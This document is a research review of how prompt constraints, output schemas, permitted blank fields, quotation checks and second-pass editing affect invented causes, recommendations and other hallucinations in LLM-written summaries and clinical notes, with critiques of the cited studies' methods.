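*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) compared seven prompts, none of which prohibited additions. Six open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, summarised eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology with each prompt, producing 336 summaries.

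The baseline prompt was "Summarise:" followed by the abstract. One alternative specified "a concise abstract", and another also required five sections, from Background to Conclusion. The remaining four repeated one or two sentences of the abstract at the end of the prompt. Two of these repeated the sentences closest in meaning to "result", "method" and "conclusion". The other two repeated sentences chosen at random from the rest, to check whether extra text alone made a difference.

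Jaaouine and King scored each summary on its similarity to the abstract. Three of their six measures were versions of ROUGE, which counts shared words or word sequences. The others also give some credit for similar meaning. Averaged over all six, the baseline scored 0.545 out of 1. Repeating two key sentences raised the score to 0.632, and repeating two random ones raised it to 0.680. Asking for a concise abstract lowered the score from the baseline to 0.505, with a significant fall on the three measures that credit similar meaning. The version with five sections scored 0.576, which was not a significant improvement.

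The researchers use similarity to judge whether a summary is free of hallucination, but similarity is a poor way to detect added causes. Suppose the source is "Visits rose from 118 in February to 171 in May and fell to 149 in June." ROUGE-1, in its basic form, is the share of the source's words that reappear in the summary.

- A summary that copies the sentence and adds "because of pollen" contains all 16 words and scores 100%.
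- "Visits climbed by 53 to a peak in May, then dropped by 22" is accurate and adds nothing, but it shares only four words with the source and scores 25%.

The copied sentence would score slightly lower on measures that also penalise extra words, but it would still score far higher than the others. Repeating part of the abstract may have raised the scores simply by encouraging the models to copy more of it. Random sentences worked better than key ones, which fits that explanation because a random sentence gives the model no guidance about what matters. Asking for a concise text may have lowered the scores just by making the summaries shorter.

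Nobody read the summaries to check for unsupported statements. Eight abstracts from one field are also too few to generalise from, as Jaaouine and King acknowledge. The prompt with a "Conclusion" section might even have encouraged verdicts, and the scores could not have shown this.

### A fair test of the four constraints

A direct comparison would need varied sources, such as tables of hospital visits, sales and river levels, with labels that suggest an obvious explanation. Each model would describe every source with the plain instruction and again with each of the four constraints. Everything else, including the model version, temperature and length limit, would stay the same. Each constraint should have at least three wordings, because wording mattered so much in Farajidizaji and Raina's study. A worked example makes the prompt much longer, so testing one also requires a control prompt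 with neutral text of the same length.

Plain summaries, written without any constraint, would show which additions there are to correct. *ReFormBench* (2026) uses this approach for formatting. It takes each model's unconstrained answer to a question and sets requirements that the answer doesn't already meet. For summaries, researchers could report results separately for the sources where a model added a cause when it had no constraint. They would need new plain summaries of those sources for comparison, because some of the causes would disappear on a second run by chance.

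Two people should label the claims in each summary, with the summaries shuffled and the instructions removed so that they don't know which constraint produced it. They would still need the source and the list of requested kinds of statement. They should count recommendations, verdicts and predictions as well as causes, since a ban on causes could lead a model to add advice instead.

Researchers also need to count the facts that each constraint causes the model to omit. Before generating summaries, they should list the facts that a good description of each source must contain. For the asthma table, these would be the low in February, the peak in May, the fall in June and any footnote that changes how to read the figures. A constraint that halves the number of added causes but makes the model drop the footnote may leave readers worse off.

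The number of summaries depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of plain summaries contain an unrequested addition, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 15%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118.

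The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% power. Testing the plain instruction and four constraints would take 590 summaries per model, before any other wordings or controls. Dividing the 5% risk among the four comparisons with the plain instruction raises the number of summaries per condition to about 168.

These should be summaries of 118 different sources, because running the asthma table 118 times would show only how a constraint affects that table. The formula treats the conditions as separate samples. Using the same sources in every condition usually makes differences easier to detect, so 118 is a conservative figure in that respect.

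Labelling errors increase the number of summaries needed. If the true rate fell from 30% to 15%, a detector with 80% recall and 95% specificity would show a fall from 27.5% to about 16%, and the test would need about 210 summaries per condition. Rare additions require even more. The older models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested added a recommendation to 2.5% of their summaries, and detecting a fall to half that rate would take about 1,850 summaries per condition, even with perfect labels.

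## Output formats, empty fields and second-pass editing

A summary's format can also limit what a model adds. Suppose the hospital gives the model a *schema*, a fixed list of fields to fill, instead of asking for two sentences. Models usually return such output as JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value so other software can read it. Some fields leave much more room for additions than others.

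| Field | Permitted content | Room for an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Month with most visits | A month from January to June | None |
| Change from February to May | A number | None |
| Outlook | "Improving" or "worsening" | Forces a verdict |
| Comments | Any text | A cause, a recommendation or a verdict |
| Action items | A list of actions | Recommendations, even if the source has none |

If a schema has fields only for a month and a number, and software rejects anything else, the model has nowhere to mention pollen as a cause. If the month field accepts any text, the model can still write "May (pollen season)". The strict schema would also exclude useful caveats, such as a footnote saying that the June figure covers only three weeks.

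An "Action items" field, by contrast, is a request for recommendations, so an invented recommendation there is a hallucination but not, strictly, an unrequested addition. The distinction hardly matters to someone who acts on the advice. Many people also reuse one template for every document and may not want an action when the source contains none.

A length target can also lead to filler. Six monthly totals provide enough material for three or four sentences, so a model that has to write 200 words about them will probably repeat itself or add causes and advice.

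Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured how well sources supported successive parts of a summary. They tested four models, all now old, on Wikipedia texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, and used an entailment model to score each fact from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of the longest texts, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also fell towards the end, but Mistral 7B's mostly did not. In a separate comparison on news articles, scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered. The scores cover every kind of error, so they don't show how much of the decline came from causes or advice.

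In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models list the information on a given topic in sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. Apart from the first few bullet points, which were often broad openings, later points were less accurate than earlier ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" points stating a lesson or conclusion, which may partly explain the lower accuracy of later points.

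Belem and colleagues report that up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, but they counted a point as hallucinated if it didn't match a reference point on the topic, even if it was an accurate statement about something else. They read more than 700 points themselves and found that most errors were generic remarks or failures to follow the instructions. In the news summaries, no more than 9% of any model's errors were fabrications.

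### Errors in the Plan section of clinical notes

Clinical notes usually have a Plan section for tests, prescriptions and follow-up. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recorded which sections of such notes contained errors. They all worked for Tortus AI, which develops software for writing clinical notes, so they had a commercial interest in the results.

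The study included 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each producing 25 notes from consultation transcripts. Most used mock primary care consultations and a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

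The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of them (1.47%) and classed 84 of these as major.

| Type | Meaning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information with no basis in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denial of a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | A mixture of unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | A cause for a condition without explicit support | 20 |

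The 20 causal errors amount to about one in every 650 sentences. The rate could be higher for the asthma table. In a consultation, the doctor often explains the patient's symptoms, so the model has less reason to supply a cause of its own. Many of the prompts also banned anything absent from the transcript.

The scheme has no separate category for recommendations or verdicts. An invented follow-up appointment would count as a fabrication, and fabrications appeared mainly in the Plan section. Major hallucinations were also most common there, at 21%, compared with 10.5% in Assessment and 5.2% in Symptoms. These percentages don't account for the length of each section. Still, a mistake in the plan is especially dangerous, because colleagues and patients may act on it directly.

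Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 17%), but there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

The overall rate also combines very different conditions. One failed experiment accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and clinicians wrote the notes in another experiment. Comparisons between individual experiments are more informative about formats.

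### Two prompts, with and without a ban on causes

The prompt for Experiment 3 included the instruction "DO NOT add associate or relate causes for medical conditions", with an exception for causes the physician had specified. Experiment 8 used a prompt without this instruction, yet its notes had fewer major hallucinations.

| | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ban on added causes | Yes | No |
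| General ban on content absent from the transcript | Yes | Yes |
| Plan section | Headings such as "Follow up" | A request for any plan "mentioned in the transcript" |
| Sections with no content | "[NOT MENTIONED]" | "[NOT MENTIONED]", or leave the section out |
| Style rules | 3 | 10 |
| Major hallucinations in 25 notes | 4 | 1 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 |

The second prompt differed in its template, its treatment of empty sections and its style rules, any of which could have affected the result. It also kept the general ban, which rules out an unstated cause just as a specific ban does. The result therefore does not show that the ban on causes was useless or harmful.

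The counts are also too small to show a difference between the prompts. If each of the five major hallucinations had been equally likely to occur under either prompt, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen 37.5% of the time. The totals also combine every type of hallucination, so the fall from 4 to 1 doesn't show whether causal errors became less common. At the study's average rate, 25 notes would contain only about one causal error, so even a ban that worked perfectly could hardly have shown an effect.

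A useful test would be to add the ban to the prompt from Experiment 8, change nothing else and use hundreds of transcripts. The wording of the Plan section is worth testing separately, because a bare heading such as "Follow up" suggests that every note should include a follow-up, while "any plan mentioned in the transcript" allows for none.

### Extracting facts first and filling a schema

In Experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript down into short facts and then wrote the note from them. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47, and minor omissions from 114 to 188. The notes were also worse than those from the company's original prompt.

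The rise from 4 to 25 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Asgari and colleagues don't establish the cause, but short facts can lose important context. If a doctor says, "We could try a steroid inhaler if this doesn't work", the extracted fact might be only "steroid inhaler", and the model might then record a prescription the doctor never made.

Four other experiments used *function calling*, in which the model fills the fields of a schema instead of writing a document. The prompts required every field and told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" when the transcript had nothing for a field. The first version, Experiment 6, produced 4 hallucinations in 25 notes but had 61 major and 130 minor omissions. By Experiment 11, the researchers had added style rules and restricted the headings to Description of Problem, History, Examination and Comments. Major omissions fell to zero and minor ones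 to 54.

Hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3, and two of the three were major. The final headings did not include Plan, but advice could still appear under Comments. Experiment 8, which had a Plan section, produced one major hallucination, so these results are not evidence that removing the heading helped. They show that a schema with few hallucinations can lose a lot of information, and that better instructions can recover much of it.

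A more recent study found errors in summaries even though the template had no field for a plan. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) describes a commercial service at a hospital in Kyoto that fills nine fields from patients' records. The company doesn't disclose which model it uses. In 11 summaries, Nakano and Imura found one omission and 19 hallucinations. Only one of the hallucinations was causal. Twelve were contextual errors, typically old test results presented as current, and six were fabrications, such as diagnoses inferred from symptoms.

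They suggest splitting the long prompt into simpler stages with checks between them. The failure of Experiment 5 is a reason to test this carefully, although that experiment had no check between its two steps.

### Permitted blanks

A template that permits an entry such as "none stated" can give a model an alternative to inventing content, but some models invent it anyway. Belem and colleagues changed 250 of their tests so that the documents never discussed the requested topic, and told the models to answer "No insights found" if they found nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining 71% of the time on news articles. Models were more likely to write a summary when given more documents.

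All these models are now old, and no one appears to have repeated this test on current ones. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. Usman asked thirteen models to describe the public reaction to a social media post from a record that gave the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies. The models answered in prose, in a schema with the option "insufficient evidence", or in a schema that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

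| Model | Prose | Schema with a permitted blank | Schema with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Allowing a blank field solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% in the last column because it always refused to fill the schema and explained why in prose. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. These refusals were honest, but they would cause software that expects JSON to fail.

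The type of field also mattered. In a second test, the models completed a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials, because the mood field accepted only items from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted text, so it could write "no quote available". A fixed list of options such as "improving" and "worsening" should therefore include "not stated".

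Telling models not to infer something worked less well than letting them leave the field empty. Usman told six models not to infer the public's mood, and four still invented one when the schema required an answer. Each model had only ten trials, but the result suggests that an instruction that works in prose may fail once a company switches to a schema.

Usman's inputs contained no relevant evidence, while most real documents contain some. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested eight open models on 558 real documents, including meeting transcripts with action items and emails with requests. Some schemas required more list entries than the document contained. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three entries. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

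The middle column below covers documents with fewer items than a minimum of three or five. The last column covers documents with no items, where the minimum, if any, was one.

| Condition | Lists with too many entries | Lists with an entry when there should be none |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum stated in the schema | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum stated, but fewer allowed | 31.0% | 31.8% |
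| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, but "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

Even without a minimum number of entries, the models listed something in about a third of the cases where the document contained nothing of the requested kind. A model can therefore invent an action for an "Action items" field even when it isn't explicitly pressed to fill it. Stating a minimum added about 0.9 entries to the average list of email requests, but only 0.2 to the average list of meeting actions, an increase that could be due to chance.

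Allowing fewer entries reduced padding, but the models missed 24.3% of real items, up from 17.0% with no minimum. Models can leave a field blank when the information is present but hard to find. Tests of a template should therefore include documents with and without content for each field. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, counts an invented value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination, and a missing field that should have a value as an omission.

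Extra reasoning did not reliably prevent padding. When Barali and Paudel switched it on for Qwen3.5-9B and stated a minimum number of entries, the share of lists with too many entries rose from about 45% to about 82%. For most of the padded lists, the model's reasoning text included a remark that the document had too few items.

### Fields that quote evidence

A template can also require a quotation from the source beside each claim. A meeting summary might pair the action "Order more inhalers" with "I'll order more inhalers on Friday". Software can then check that the quotation occurs in the transcript, and a reader can check that it supports the action. The asthma table contains nothing suitable to quote for the pollen claim.

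Checking that quoted text appears in the source is much weaker than checking that it supports the claim. Software can confirm that "171" is in the asthma table, but that number doesn't support "clinics should stock more inhalers". In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, more than a third of the claims with a valid quotation went beyond what the quotation supported.

Barali and Paudel measured what happens if software accepts a list entry only when its exact words occur in the document. Almost no invented entries passed, but 46.6% of all the surplus entries under a stated minimum did, because most of them were real text of the wrong kind, such as the email's sign-off. The check would also have deleted 19.4% of the correct entries.

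This check works especially badly for meeting actions because they are usually paraphrases. A separate evidence field avoids the problem by letting the model word the action freely and quote the transcript beside it. The quotation still needs enough context. "I'll order more inhalers" would be misleading evidence if the speaker had continued, "but only if the budget allows it".

Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025), in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, built a meeting tool with a similar feature. One model selected important remarks from the transcript, and another rewrote them as notes or tasks. Users could click "show context" to see up to three remarks before and after the original. Seven Microsoft employees tried the tool on their own meetings. Some found three remarks too few to understand a decision and wanted the full transcript or the video.

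The tool produced no notes when its model was not confident enough that any remark was important. This avoids filler but can leave out things that mattered, and some participants noticed that main points of discussion were missing. The tool used small models that were already old, so these problems may be less common in newer products.

### A second pass that deletes or rewrites

A second pass removes claims from a finished summary that the source doesn't support or the user didn't request. It uses the same detection steps as a count of additions, so it deletes any claim that those steps wrongly flag and leaves in any addition they miss. The detector in the earlier example would delete 48 of the 60 additions, reducing them from 5% of claims to about 1%, but it would also delete 57 legitimate claims, or 5% of the legitimate content.

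The editor should delete only the words that state the unrequested cause. In "Visits rose from 118 in February to 171 in May because of pollen", those are the last three words. Deleting the whole sentence would also remove the trend.

Belem and colleagues tried several simple filters on summaries by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. One kept only the first five points in the list, and the others removed points that were repeated, were off-topic or only restated the topic. The filters reduced hallucinated content by up to 7 percentage points, but also reduced relevant content by up to 6. Keeping the first five points gave the best balance, probably because later points were less accurate. The off-topic filter made the news summaries slightly worse overall, and Belem and colleagues suspect that the model it used was poor at recognising off-topic points.

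In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) created QMSum Mistake, a set of 200 meeting summaries that people had labelled for nine types of error. Older models wrote 169 of the summaries, each with at least one error, and the other 31 had none. GPT-4 Turbo then had to judge whether each summary contained each type of error.

It worked best when the researchers ran it separately for each type of error and asked it to explain its reasoning. They reported an average accuracy of about 89%, although the figures in their table average about 87%. The two types closest to unrequested additions were among the hardest to detect, with accuracy of 81% for irrelevant content and 72% for hallucinations. Since 62% of the summaries contained a hallucination, flagging every summary would have been 62% accurate. The average false positive rate was between 12% and 15%, depending on the setup, so an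 editor acting on the flags would sometimes have changed a good summary.

Kirstein and colleagues next had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the faulty summaries and ranked the results against other versions, with lower ranks being better. The original summaries had an average rank of 6.75. Rewriting them with full explanations of their errors improved this to 3.75, slightly better than the 4.04 for summaries written by people. First condensing the explanations into a plan of what to add, remove or change improved the average only to 5.61. Summaries rewritten from the plan often lacked detail and were rated 2.62 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 3.14 for those rewritten with the full explanations.

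These rankings are encouraging but don't show that rewriting removed the hallucinations. GPT-4 Turbo found the errors, rewrote the summaries and ranked the results, and people checked part of the ranking. The study doesn't report how many errors of each type remained. Unlike deletion, rewriting can also introduce new claims.

Asgari and colleagues also tested second-pass revision. Experiment 14 added it to the method from Experiment 11, and Experiment 15 applied it to a note that already contained hallucinations and omissions. The article doesn't give error counts for either experiment, so it provides little evidence of whether revision worked.

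A second pass that checks only the format can make additions more common. Some software automatically returns a list to the model if it has fewer entries than the schema requires. When Barali and Paudel returned such lists once, Qwen3.5-9B's share of lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%, and Kimi K3's rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. The models' first lists had often been correct, and the models added filler in response to the error message. A safer message would let the model confirm that the source has no more items, but the researchers did not test one.

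People can do the second pass instead. At the Kyoto hospital, therapists corrected every draft and chose which suggested comorbidities to keep. The median time to complete a summary, including these checks, fell from 23 to 10 minutes, but the therapists timed themselves and the study didn't count the errors left in the final versions.

People may also be reluctant to delete. One participant in the Microsoft study worried about removing something important to others. If the tool hid a doubtful action item instead of deleting it, colleagues could still restore it.
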